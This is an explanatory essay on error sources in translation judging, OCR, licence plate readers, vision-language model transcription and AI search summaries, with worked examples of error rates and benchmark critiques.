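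LLM judges can recreate the problem of 2025, because developers also use them to build translation systems. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write several versions of each passage and used LLM judges to pick the best by comparing them in pairs. If a similar judge scores the finished translations, it is likely to favor the same qualities they were selected for.

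*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), which ranked that year's entries in 21 language pairs using an LLM judge without reference translations, shows another possible bias. GPT 5.5 and two specialised systems, Wayfinder and Lumen, were consistently near the top, and small open models were near the bottom. The results for the human entries were harder to interpret. The judge may have scored polished translations above first drafts. Or it may have scored edited machine output, which stays close to the structure of the source, more leniently than the freer choices people make when they translate from scratch. In the second case, a good translator would lose points for rewriting a sentence so that it reads naturally.

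## Optical character recognition and where its errors fall

A printed page has only one correct transcript, so OCR is easier to score than translation. Conventional OCR software works in stages, each using the previous stage's output, so an early mistake can ruin text that later stages would have read correctly. Vision-language models, which transcribe an image in one step, make different kinds of errors.

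### From page image to text

The software first straightens the page and usually turns pixels darker than a chosen threshold black and the rest white. On a faded page, too dark a threshold erases thin strokes, so an "e" can lose its crossbar and become a "c". If the threshold is too light, stains and ink showing through from the back of the paper become stray marks.

In the next step, layout detection, the software divides the page into blocks, lines and words and decides the order in which to read them. Tanner and colleagues describe this as a significant problem for newspapers because it gets harder as the layout becomes more complex. If the software misses the gap between two columns, it reads across both and joins half a sentence from one article to half a sentence from another. A spelling check can miss this error because every word may still be correct. In a table, a similar mistake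 can put a price beside the wrong item.

Traditional software recognises text by cutting each word into separate characters and comparing their shapes with stored examples from many typefaces. A cut in the wrong place can turn "rn" into "m". Many newer programs avoid the cutting by using a neural network that reads a whole line at once, but the network can still confuse similar shapes such as 6 and 8.

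The last stage uses a dictionary or a language model to correct unlikely words. For an image *x*, the software in effect picks the word *w* with the highest value of

*P*(*x* | *w*) × *P*(*w*)

where the first factor measures how well the word explains the shapes on the page and the second how common the word is. This is how "tbe" becomes "the". But suppose the shapes fit the surname "Smyth" five times as well as "Smith", and "Smith" is 200 times as common. The software then prefers "Smith" by 40 to 1. The correction stage fixes many errors in ordinary words, but it also adds silent errors to rare ones, because "Smith" looks like a perfectly good reading.

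### Scoring one line of text

Take an invented line from a newspaper of the 1780s, when printers still used the long s (ſ), which looks much like an f.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Reference | Mr Hornby sold 65 sacks of corn |
| OCR output | Mr Homby fold 85 sa cks of corn |

CER and WER use the same formula:

error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of units the software replaced, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number in the reference. The units are characters (including spaces) for CER and words for WER.

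| Unit | *S* | *D* | *I* | *N* | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 3 (r→m, s→f, 6→8) | 1 (n) | 1 (the space in "sa cks") | 31 | 5/31 = 16.1% |
| Words | 4 (Hornby, sold, 65, sacks) | 0 | 1 (cks) | 7 | 5/7 = 71.4% |

About 84% of the characters in this line are correct, almost the same as the British Library's average for its 19th-century newspapers. The newspapers still had 78% of their words right because their errors clustered, while the errors here are spread across four words. A dictionary check might fix "sa cks", but it would not correct "fold" or "85" because both are valid. A search for "Hornby" would miss the line.

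Like WER, CER can exceed 100%. A program that produces 20 characters for a five-letter street sign has a CER of at least 300%. In *DISCO*, Benkirane, Goldwater and colleagues (2026) tested commercial OCR systems from Microsoft and Mistral on three kinds of material. The average CER was 9.9% on English handwriting, 71% on French medical prescriptions and 319% on multilingual text in photographs of street scenes. The last figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 211% to 428%. The unweighted average of the three is 133%, which is not close to the rate for any of the materials.

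### Names, numbers and old type

The correction stage has less information to use when a word is rare. Many surnames and place names are missing from dictionaries, and numbers are even harder to correct, because 65 and 85 are equally plausible in most sentences. Tables and lists consist mostly of names and numbers, with few surrounding words to show which reading makes sense. Old typefaces contain shapes that the software may not have been trained on, and folds, stains and faded ink obscure parts of the letters.

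People often look up these same names and numbers. A family historian searches for a surname, usually in lists of births and deaths, and someone studying prices needs the digits. Tanner and colleagues note that newspapers with many such lists can have higher error rates because the lists contain so many names and numbers.

They sampled about 1% of the more than two million pages in the 19th-century archive, which covers 48 newspapers, and checked two 100-word passages on each sampled page. They also report averages for the Burney Collection, the library's newspapers from the 17th and 18th centuries.

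| Share read correctly | 19th-century newspapers | Burney Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 83.6% | 75.6% |
| All words | 78% | 65% |
| Significant words | 68.4% | 48.4% |
| Significant words with a capital letter | 63.4% | 47.4% |
| Groups of digits | 64.1% | 59.3% |

OCR read digits less accurately than significant words in the 19th-century newspapers, but much more accurately in the Burney Collection. The likely reason is the long s, which causes errors in words but doesn't affect numbers. Tanner and colleagues blame it for making the older collection very difficult to search.

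The averages also hide differences between newspapers. About two thirds of the 19th-century newspapers had a character accuracy above 80%, but only a quarter had a significant-word accuracy that high. In the experience of Tanner and colleagues, automatic OCR usually exceeded 99.98% character accuracy only on text printed after 1950, and rarely exceeded 85% on pages from before 1900. Software correctly rated at 99% for clean modern pages could therefore get one character in six wrong on a library's pre-1900 pages.

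Current systems are better, but the 9.9% CER on handwriting can't be compared directly with the 2009 newspaper figures because the handwriting came from a standard research collection rather than worn newsprint.

### Effects on search and text analysis

Many search engines also look for near matches, so a search for "Hornby" might still find "Homby". Tanner and colleagues estimate that such a search finds more than 95% of what it should when word accuracy is above 80%, and that its performance drops steeply when word accuracy is lower. They base this estimate on their experience, not the British Library measurements, and it relies on important words appearing several times in a story.

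A name may appear only once in a death notice. At 63.4% accuracy, an exact search for the surname would miss more than a third of such notices. A search for both first name and surname would find about 40% if the errors were independent, and somewhat more if they cluster. The searcher sees no sign of the missing notices and may conclude that the newspaper never printed one.

Recognition errors can also look like historical change. The software read 68.4% of significant words correctly in the British Library's 19th-century newspapers, but only 48.4% in its 18th-century newspapers. If a word was equally common in both collections and was read as accurately as the average significant word, a count would find it 41% more often in the 19th-century newspapers. The long s also creates false matches. The software misreads it as an f, turning "same" into "fame", so a count of "fame" in 18th-century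 newspapers may largely measure how often "same" appeared.

Strange, Wodak and Wood (2014), in *Mining for the Meanings of a Murder*, ask whether correcting OCR text before analysis is worth the labour. The answer depends partly on which texts are being compared, because errors that affect them all equally mostly cancel out, while errors that vary with date, typeface or newspaper can distort the comparison.

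Another option is to use only the best text. Booth, Shoemaker and Gaizauskas (2022), in *A Language Modelling Approach to Quality Assessment of OCR’ed Historical Text*, score the British Library's newspaper transcripts with a language model to find those best suited to further computer analysis. Garbled text scores badly because the model assigns its words a low probability, but a plausible error such as 85 for 65 would probably go undetected. Keeping only the clean transcripts could also skew a study if it excludes cheaply printed or badly preserved newspapers more often than others.

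### Xerox scanners that changed digits

Wrong digits can enter a document even when no text recognition takes place. Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes how a Xerox machine changed the room sizes on a construction plan in July 2013. One figure went from 21.11 to 14.13, according to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*. The false digits looked as clear as the real ones. Kriesel noticed the problem only because a large room was labelled with a smaller size than the room beside it. Another error, 65 changed to 85, was noticed because it broke the ascending order of a table of costs.

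Kriesel had switched OCR off. The fault was in the image compression, which saved space by cutting the page into small patches, grouping those that looked alike, and storing one patch from each group to use in place of the others. When the matching was too loose, a 6 could end up in a group of 8s, and the PDF showed a crisp 8 in its place. The file format, JBIG2, also permits a lossless method that stores how each patch differs from the one representing its group. That would have preserved the 6, but Xerox's software appears to have left this step out.

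Kriesel reported the problem to Xerox on 25 July, but its support staff had never heard of it. On 6 August a Xerox vice president, Rick Dastin, told him that the company knew the "normal" compression setting could swap characters and that the manual mentioned it. Xerox advised customers to use the factory default, a higher-quality setting, and said the problem would not occur with it. Three days later Kriesel reproduced the problem at that quality setting.

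Xerox then admitted that a software bug also affected the default and highest settings, though it said substitutions were much less likely at those settings, according to TechCentral.ie's *Impact of Xerox character-substitution bug wider than thought*. Xerox (2013) promised a patch that would eliminate substitutions in every mode. Dastin's *First Wave of Xerox Scanning Software Patches Ready* (2013) announced the first patches on 22 August and described the errors as uncommon and limited to "stress documents", such as pages with very small type or stray pixels. Kriesel disagrees, saying that small but perfectly readable characters also changed. He tested the patch before its release and found that it removed the pattern matching completely.

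According to Kriesel, the bug was eight years old by then and affected hundreds of thousands of machines. A patch can't repair earlier scans, because the files no longer contain the original shapes. In March 2015 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security banned JBIG2 for archiving.

An OCR accuracy test would not reveal this kind of corruption if the evaluators worked from the scan. If the paper has 65 but the scan shows 85, software that reads the scan correctly will output 85, and a typist preparing the reference text will type 85 too, so the measured error will be zero.

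### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

A wrong phrase can also spread from one text to others. "Vegetative electron microscopy" means nothing, but by February 2025 nearly two dozen articles contained it or a close variant, according to Retraction Watch (2025). In 2022, a Russian chemist first drew attention to the phrase, which appeared in a paper on cleaning wastewater. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, then searched for it and found it in several more papers, mostly by authors from Iran.

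Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from software misreading a page layout. In a two-column article from 1959, "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that missed the gap between the columns would have joined the words, and a language model trained on the resulting text might have put the phrase into machine-written papers. He offered this as speculation, but a Google search for the phrase returns the 1959 article, which suggests that its digital text contains the error.

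Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found the same column error in two papers from the 1950s, but attribute the phrase in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 to translation. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so "scanning electron microscopy", a common laboratory technique, could be mistranslated as "vegetative electron microscopy". Readers of Retraction Watch had already pointed out the similarity between the two words.

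Snoswell and colleagues also gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. The models most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use as training data.

Translation better explains the first Iranian papers. They appeared before GPT-3, and the earlier models didn't produce the phrase. It also explains why so many of the authors were Iranian, which a scanning error in an American journal does not. GPT-3 may have learned the phrase partly from the faulty scans, but it could also have learned it from the Iranian papers. Once models had learned it, people who used them for writing or translation could spread it without seeing either source.

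Human review did not always catch the error. Elsevier at first defended "vegetative electron microscopy" in one of its journals as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose from bacteria. It later issued a correction.

### Licence plate readers and rare targets

A licence plate reader photographs passing cars, reads their plates and compares them with a list of wanted vehicles. It makes many of the same errors as other OCR systems. BGR's *4 Reasons Why Automatic License Plate Readers Make Mistakes* mentions confusion between O and 0, I and 1, and B and 8, as well as problems with dirt, bad weather and poorly placed cameras. Because hardly any of the cars scanned are wanted, even a small error rate can produce more false alerts than true ones.

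Suppose, using invented figures, that cameras read 1,000,000 plates, 100 of which belong to wanted cars, and the software reads 98% of plates correctly. It detects 98 of the wanted cars and misreads about 20,000 other plates. If one in 40 of those misreadings matches a wanted car's plate, there are about 500 false alerts, or 0.05% of all plates read.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
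| Wanted cars | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Other cars | 500 | 999,400 | 999,900 |
| All cars | 598 | 999,402 | 1,000,000 |

Only 98 of the 598 alerts, or 16%, are right, yet the system makes the correct decision for 99.95% of cars. Software that never raised an alert would be right about 99.99% of them, because it would be wrong only about the 100 wanted cars.

In general, the share of alerts that are right is

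*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

where *b* is the base rate (the share of cars that are wanted), *d* the share of wanted cars that the system detects, and *f* the share of other cars that trigger a false alert. For 95% of alerts to be right in this example, *f* would have to fall from one car in 2,000 to about one in 190,000. The length of the list matters too. If a city doubles its list by adding cars that never pass its cameras, a misread plate is about twice as likely to match something, and false alerts roughly double without any change in reading accuracy.

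### Police stops after false alerts

In April 2024 police in Toledo, Ohio, stopped Brandon Upchurch after a Flock Safety camera read the 7 on his plate as a 2 and flagged the plate as stolen. A police dog injured him during the stop, and officers arrested him, according to Briefly's *A $7.5 billion cop-tech darling runs headfirst into human consequences*, a summary of a news report. In February 2026 police in Sherwood, Arkansas, handcuffed a couple at gunpoint after a camera misread their plate and the officer did not notice the error in time. Their six-week-old baby was in the back of the car, Carscoops reports. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) includes the Sherwood stop among dozens of wrongful stops and arrests.

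In other cases the camera read the plate correctly but the police record was wrong. Police near Milwaukee stopped a woman at gunpoint twice in one week because staff had not removed an outdated alert linking her car to a homicide. Milwaukee police called the error a personnel problem, according to Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake*.

A stop in Plymouth, Minnesota, in June 2026 is harder to classify. The journalist Joel Feder was test-driving a Range Rover with the New Jersey manufacturer's plate "34 10 DTM", on which the "10" is smaller than the rest. The national crime database listed a plate reported stolen in California without all its numbers. CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen* reports that the entry was "34 DTM", according to Flock. For Feder's plate to match, the software must have either also skipped the small digits or accepted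 a partial match.

An incomplete entry like this could match every plate in a series where only the small digits differ. Police in Nebraska held another journalist for 90 minutes in a press car from the same manufacturer, possibly for this reason. In his own account, *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (Pickup Truck Talk, 2026), he blames the recognition system for matching the wrong vehicle and says the police database then could not verify the car's identification number.

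Police can also draw the wrong conclusion without a misread plate or a faulty record. San Diego police jailed Hugo Parra for a month after an attempted carjacking because he was riding in a car that roughly matched the description. According to a lawsuit described in Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month* (2026), police should have known from the time on the camera image that it was not the car they wanted.

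Such mistakes can also be expensive for the police. A court brief from NYU Law (2026) cites a $1.9 million settlement with a Colorado family after police handcuffed Black girls and held them at gunpoint.

After the Plymouth stop, Flock said that "situations like this are rare" and that an alert should not be the whole basis for a stop. They probably are rare as a share of all the plates its cameras read. Fstoppers puts the network at roughly 120,000 cameras, and if each saw only 100 cars a day, that would be over four billion reads a year. But an officer deciding whether to draw a gun needs to know how often alerts are wrong, which can't be determined from the number of reads or the reading accuracy. An audit could measure this by checking a random sample of alerts against both the photographs and the original police reports. Checking the photograph alone would have exposed the misread 7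 in Toledo, but not the outdated alert in Milwaukee.

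## Vision-language models that rewrite what they read

Conventional OCR software often makes visible errors, such as "tbe" for "the" or a row of stray symbols where a stain covers the text. A vision-language model, which generates text from an image, is more likely to return a well-formed sentence that differs from the one on the page. These models make fewer errors on average on difficult scans, but their errors are harder to notice.

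### From image patches to words

A vision-language model divides the page image into small patches, and a network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its language model takes these lists as input, just as a chatbot takes a typed question, and writes the transcript one token at a time. The process is similar to translation, but the source is the page image.

Conventional software also favours common words, but in a separate correction stage that users can often turn off. A vision-language model uses the same network to recognise letters and predict text, and it bases its predictions on whole sentences.

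Suppose a stain covers the last digit of "Room 214". Conventional software may output a stray symbol or nothing if it finds no recognisable shape. A language model will probably write a digit, unless its training has taught it to mark illegible characters, because a digit is far more likely than a stray symbol to follow "Room 21". If the image gives no clue, that digit has about a one in ten chance of being right, and "Room 217" looks as trustworthy to a reader as "Room 214".

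### Misspellings that disappear

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Mohta and colleagues tested this tendency by misspelling some of the words of four or more letters in 891 scientific papers and 815 documents from the code-sharing site GitHub. They used three kinds of misspelling, which turned "standard" into "xkpmewqi" (random letters), "sdanartd" (inner letters shuffled) or "stsnbard" (some letters replaced by similar-looking ones). They then turned the altered text into page images, so they knew exactly what text each page contained. In the prompt, they told the models not to add any text that was not in the document, but did not mention misspellings.

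The table shows word-level F1 scores for the scientific papers. F1 combines the share of output words that are correct with the share of the page's words that the model found.

| Model | Type | Original papers | Random letters | Shuffled letters | Similar letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 90.7 | −9.9 | −11.4 | −14.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | General | 92.6 | −1.9 | −6.5 | −12.4 |
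| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | Specialised in OCR | 90.0 | −4.7 | −8.7 | −8.5 |
| MinerU2.5 | Specialised in OCR | 89.7 | −2.2 | −3.2 | −7.6 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | Specialised in OCR | 89.7 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −2.9 |
| GLM-OCR | Specialised in OCR | 91.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Tesseract | Conventional | 89.0 | −0.8 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

The larger Qwen model copied random letters almost as well as ordinary text, so difficulty recognizing letters does not explain its trouble with slightly altered words. Tesseract lost almost no accuracy on the same pages, which shows that the letters were legible. When the larger Qwen model got a word altered with similar letters wrong, it wrote the original word 80% of the time, compared with 15% for Tesseract. The altered words made up about 12% of the text, so a 12-point drop suggests that the model misread most of them.

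On the papers with similar letters, the larger Qwen model scored higher than Tesseract on character similarity (93.6 versus 89.8) but lower on words (80.2 versus 88.8). Changing "stsnbard" back to "standard" alters only two characters but makes the whole word count as wrong.

GLM-OCR had the highest word score on these pages, 90.0, so a vision-language model can transcribe misspellings faithfully. Both general-purpose models came from the Qwen3-VL family, and models from other companies may behave differently. Changing "prbolem" to "problem" can be useful to someone who only wants to know what a paper says, but a lawyer or historian may need the misspelling.

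### Changed names in an inquiry report

Ordinary documents contain far fewer misspellings than Amazon's test pages. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* used the 317-page report of a Canadian public inquiry into the Nova Scotia shootings of April 2020. The consortium, which promotes accessible reading formats such as braille and digital talking books, compared about 70,000 words of the report in each run, so the two million in the title is presumably the total for all runs. It checked differences against the printed page and ran each tool that uses a language model several times.

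| Tool | Runs | Changes per run | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBYY FineReader 14 (conventional, French enabled) | 1 | 1 | Utøya → Utoya |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, original prompt | 1 | 4 | Mae → Mac |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, told to copy verbatim | 5 | 0–2 | came → come |
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | 5 | 8–12 | disserved → dissolved |
| Marker | 7 | 7 or more | denturist → dentist |
| Mistral OCR | 5 | 7–9 | Portapique → Portuguese |

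Mistral's service changed "Portapique", the name of the community where the attacks began, to "Portuguese" at least three times in every run. Running the document again would not expose this systematic failure on a rare name, because the mistake would probably recur.

A sixth tool, Equalify Reflow, has the language model Claude edit a first draft against the page image. It changed different words on each run. One run turned "Highway 4" into "Highway 2", and another changed "reading about the shootings" to "hearing about the shootings".

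Gemini made four changes, about one per 17,500 words. This low rate is compatible with the large drops in the Amazon study, because a professionally edited report gives a model few misspellings to correct. Three of the changes concerned unusual spelling or grammar in the report, such as "theme" where the sentence needed "them". The fourth wrongly changed the surname Mae to Mac.

Telling Gemini to copy every character, even obvious mistakes, removed three of the four changes, including the wrong surname. One of the five runs with this instruction was perfect. The DAISY Consortium says no names were altered in these runs, but its list includes two changed spellings of proper nouns in Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous language. The conventional program did about as well as Gemini, with one lost accent, but a clean modern report is the easiest material for such software. The comparison also left out tables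 and paragraphs under 100 characters, where names and numbers are often most common.

### Invented text on damaged pages

*Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do when text is missing or damaged. Its test set contains 2,671 pairs of images, each an original and a damaged version, covering three tasks. Every model tested sometimes reported information as if it had seen it, even though the damage had removed the evidence. This happened more often with numbers than with text, probably because, as in conventional OCR, the surrounding words rarely show which digit is right.

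The language model's expectations are only part of the cause. Hwang and colleagues linked the hallucinations mainly to errors in the vision encoder, which could then grow as the language model wrote the text. They used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a network into another to see which part affects the result.

Filtering the answers afterwards with a language model reduced exposure to hallucinations by 36% on average and by up to 88%. At the average rate, most hallucinations would still reach the reader. A filter's usefulness also depends on how many correct readings it rejects.

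Another approach is to train the model to mark characters it cannot read. *Seeing is Believing?*, by He, Zhang and colleagues, introduces KIE-HVQA, a benchmark made from identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions with simulated blur, low contrast and hidden characters. It has 2,000 training examples and 400 test questions. In one example, the second digit of the carbohydrate content on a nutrition label is hidden. A Qwen model answered "54.1g", while the paper's model gave the 5, a marker for a hidden character, and ".1g".

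Ordinary scoring favors guessing over marking a character as unreadable. Under character error rate (CER), a wrong digit, a question mark in its place and a gap each count as one error. A guess therefore never scores worse than a marker, and it scores better when it is right. A model that guesses every hidden digit would get about a tenth of them right by chance, so its CER would be lower than that of a model that marks them all.

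He and colleagues changed the incentive by rewarding a model during training for reading legible characters correctly and declining to guess illegible ones. The model wrote several answers to each question, a rule scored them, and training made those with above-average scores more likely. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points in hallucination-free accuracy, with no significant loss on standard tasks.

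Some of that advantage may come from training on the same kinds of damage and the same answer format as the test. GPT-4o is also an old model now, so the 28 points do not show how the method compares with current systems. Still, the result shows that a fairly small model can learn to leave a gap.

### A lower error rate can be more harmful

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, compared conventional OCR with vision-language models on microfilmed documents from Uruguay's dictatorship. The vision-language models consistently had lower character and word error rates, which helps anyone searching such an archive. But they also modernised or corrected spellings, added text that was not on the page and replaced words with others that fitted the sentence but changed its meaning. Gardella and colleagues consider errors in names especially serious because they can change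 the meaning a great deal while barely affecting either error rate.

An invented line from a rent dispute shows how this happens.

| Version | Text | Character errors | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | The tenant, Ann Marsh, owes 1,480 dollars. | – | – |
| Conventional software | Tbe tenant, Ann Marsh, ovves 1,480 do1lars. | 4 | 9.5% |
| Model with a wrong amount | The tenant, Ann Marsh, owes 1,430 dollars. | 1 | 2.4% |
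| Model with a wrong name | The tenant, Ann Walsh, owes 1,480 dollars. | 2 | 4.8% |

The conventional transcript has the highest CER, but a reader can repair it without seeing the page, and a search for "Marsh" or "1,480" would find it. The transcript with the lowest CER understates the debt by 50 dollars, and the third assigns the debt to the wrong person. On a page of 2,000 characters, the wrong amount would add only 0.05 percentage points to the CER.

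Some newer benchmarks try to score errors by their consequences. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, first decided how much each kind of error should cost, then adjusted the scoring software until it behaved accordingly. A critical error, such as a changed amount, must lower the score of an otherwise correct page by at least 10 points out of 100, however long the page is. Writing 1,250 as 1250 must cost nothing. The final score is

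*S* = min(*m*, *c*)

where *m* measures how much of the content the system recovered and *c* is 1 minus the penalties for the errors found. If *m* is 0.999 and the penalties for a wrong amount add up to 0.10, the page scores 0.90.

For text formatting, such as strikethrough that cancels a sentence, the new score fell by the required amount in 96% of tests with a critical error, compared with 5% for the corresponding score in the previous version of the benchmark. The comparison favours the new score because Doulcet and colleagues designed it to meet these targets. They work for LlamaIndex, which sells document-reading software. They also set the severity levels using their own judgement, and a hospital or court could set different penalties.

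### Wrong labels and unstable rankings

Mistakes in a reference can also lower the score of an accurate transcript. The DAISY test initially used the text stored inside the PDF as its reference, and Gemini's output differed from it in 3.34% of words. Nearly all of these differences came from faults in the stored text, which had "COvID" for "COVID" and some words run together. People who use screen readers hear that faulty text when they open the PDF, so Gemini's version would be a clear improvement for them.

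*OmniDocBench* (Ouyang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most widely used benchmark for converting documents to text. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) reports an audit of a later version with 1,355 pages. Of the 21,353 blocks of text, tables and formulas that count towards the score, 2,580 (12.1%) had errors in their labels. These included extra, missing or invented words, incorrect table structures, wrong categories, and recognition errors left over from OCR.

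Several leading models score above 90% on OmniDocBench and are only 1 to 2 points apart. Correcting the labels could change their order if the errors lower some models' scores more than others'. For example, if a wrong label leaves out a word, a model that transcribes the word loses points and a model that skips it does not. Suppose all blocks count equally and the wrong labels take 10 more points per affected block from the better of two models than from the other. Its average would then be 1.2 points too low relative to the other's, enough to put it behind even if it is really one point better. The number of errors alone does not show which positions would change, but the corrected labels are public, so anyone can rescore the models.

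Rankings on OmniDocBench can change a great deal even without any correction. In *RankShift*, Afolabi and Lee (2026) scored 16 models using different ways of matching their output to the benchmark's labels, which are stored in two file formats. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's *τ*, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. When the software matched the text block by block, the rankings from the two formats had an average *τ* of only about 0.33, which means about 40 of the 120 pairs switched order. When the software compared each page as one long string, *τ* was 0.77 and about 14 pairs switched. These figures are imprecise because there are so few models, but they still suggest that a one-point lead on this benchmark is weak evidence that one model reads better than another.

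*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* also introduces a replacement, PureDocBench, which avoids hand-made labels. A language model writes each page as web code, and both the page image and the reference text are generated from that code. The benchmark has 1,475 pages in three versions: clean, with simulated damage, and recaptured, for example by photographing a printout or a screen. It includes little handwriting or old print, so it provides little evidence of how well models read archival documents.

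The best model in the May 2026 version scored about 74 out of 100, averaged over text, tables and formulas. A later revision covers 58 models, among them TeleOCR, which scored 78.6. It also includes newer general-purpose models than the studies of rewriting did. On the recaptured pages, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 75.7 and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.3, while the older specialised model MinerU2.5 scored 59.2. These scores measure overall similarity to the reference, so they do not show whether the newer models correct misspellings or invent text less often.

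Reviewers judged 83 of the recaptured images too hard to read reliably. A careful human transcriber would mark the gaps on those pages, but the benchmark still gives points only for matching the reference. Excluding those pages raised the models' scores on recaptured pages by 2.3 points on average and barely changed the ranking.

Models also changed numbers on pages that people could read easily. GLM-OCR, the most faithful model in Amazon's misspelling test, changed the total on a clean shipping document from $426,370 to $420,370, but copied the amount correctly where it was written in words. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly read a revenue increase of 11% on the clean and recaptured versions of a hotel report, but wrote 112% for the version with uneven lighting.

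## Search summaries, news answers and speech transcripts

A search assistant finds source material, then writes an answer from it. The answer can be wrong because the assistant found a bad page or misread a good one, and it comes with links in either case.

### How a search assistant writes an answer

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results page, work much like chatbots with web search. The software turns the question into one or more search queries and gets a ranked list of pages. It puts passages from some of those pages into a language model's prompt, and the model writes an answer with links beside some of the statements. The model can also use what it learned in training, so some sentences in the answer may not match any of the passages.

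Sometimes the search returns no page that settles the question. The New York Times' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* gives the example of Bob Marley's home, which became a museum in 1986, though Google's overview gave the year as 1987. The overview linked to a vague travel blog, a Facebook post with no opening date and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. People can also plant pages for the software to find. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, blogged about winning an invented hot-dog-eating contest, and a day later Google ranked him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating. Google called most such examples unrealistic searches.

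An AI assistant can give a wrong answer based on a page that was correct when it was published. In 2025, Microsoft's Copilot answered a question about bird flu by saying that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all named Francis as the current pope in some of their answers, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death.

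A summary can also be wrong when the page it draws on is right. Google's summary linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but stated that there was no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found the right tourism site but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

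Other statements have no source. In an answer about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham, the search chatbot Perplexity included two quotations that appeared in none of the linked articles and altered a third quotation.

### Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews

At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews with 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

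| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers with some unsupported content | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both correct and fully supported | about 54% | 39% |

The 54% is the product of the two figures above it (0.85 × 0.63) and was not reported by Oumi. Google cut its wrong answers by 40%, from 15% to 9%, but users could confirm fewer of the correct answers from the links.

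Oumi's software took a screenshot of each overview, converted it to text with OCR and collected the linked passages. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether the overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the cited passages supported each claim. HallOumi++ classified 67% of the claims as supported.

An unsupported claim can still be true. Oumi compared claims only with the linked passages and the pages' titles and addresses, so the evidence may have been elsewhere on the same page. The test therefore does not establish the New York Times' statement that the websites did not fully support the answers. Oumi also left out overviews whose cited passages it could not locate, and these might have scored differently. The 91% could also be too generous, because it measures only whether the overviews answered the question asked correctly. Search Engine Land's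 *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date. If the question was about his age, that overview would count as correct.

The judges were language models too, and Oumi checked them by hand on only a small sample. On 25 accurate overviews, its support checker had a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of about 3%. Since 3% of 25 is less than one overview, these rates presumably refer to individual claims. The sample is too small to show how well the checker works across thousands of topics. Outsiders can't easily repeat the check, because Oumi has not released HallOumi++. Oumi's account also names GPT-5 as the correctness judge in one place and GPT-4 in another.

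Oumi has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, and its article on the study offers readers free credits.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied to the first objection that Gemini models score within about 3 points of their SimpleQA result on a corrected version that Google made. A 3-point difference is small relative to 91% accuracy, but it is a third of the 9% error rate. The second objection is harder to answer. According to The Decoder, OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed, which makes them harder than average. But OpenAI also meant them for models without internet access, and a search engine makes many of them easier. Google's own analysis found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and the company said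 AI Overviews did better because they draw on search results.

The Decoder also points out that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides some evidence on this. It describes an experiment in which people researched political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and their knowledge increased by almost exactly the same amount. But the experiment did not test the summaries shown above search results, and someone who reads only those may learn less.

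### Tens of millions of wrong answers an hour

News coverage of the study focused on the claim that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, which is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million.

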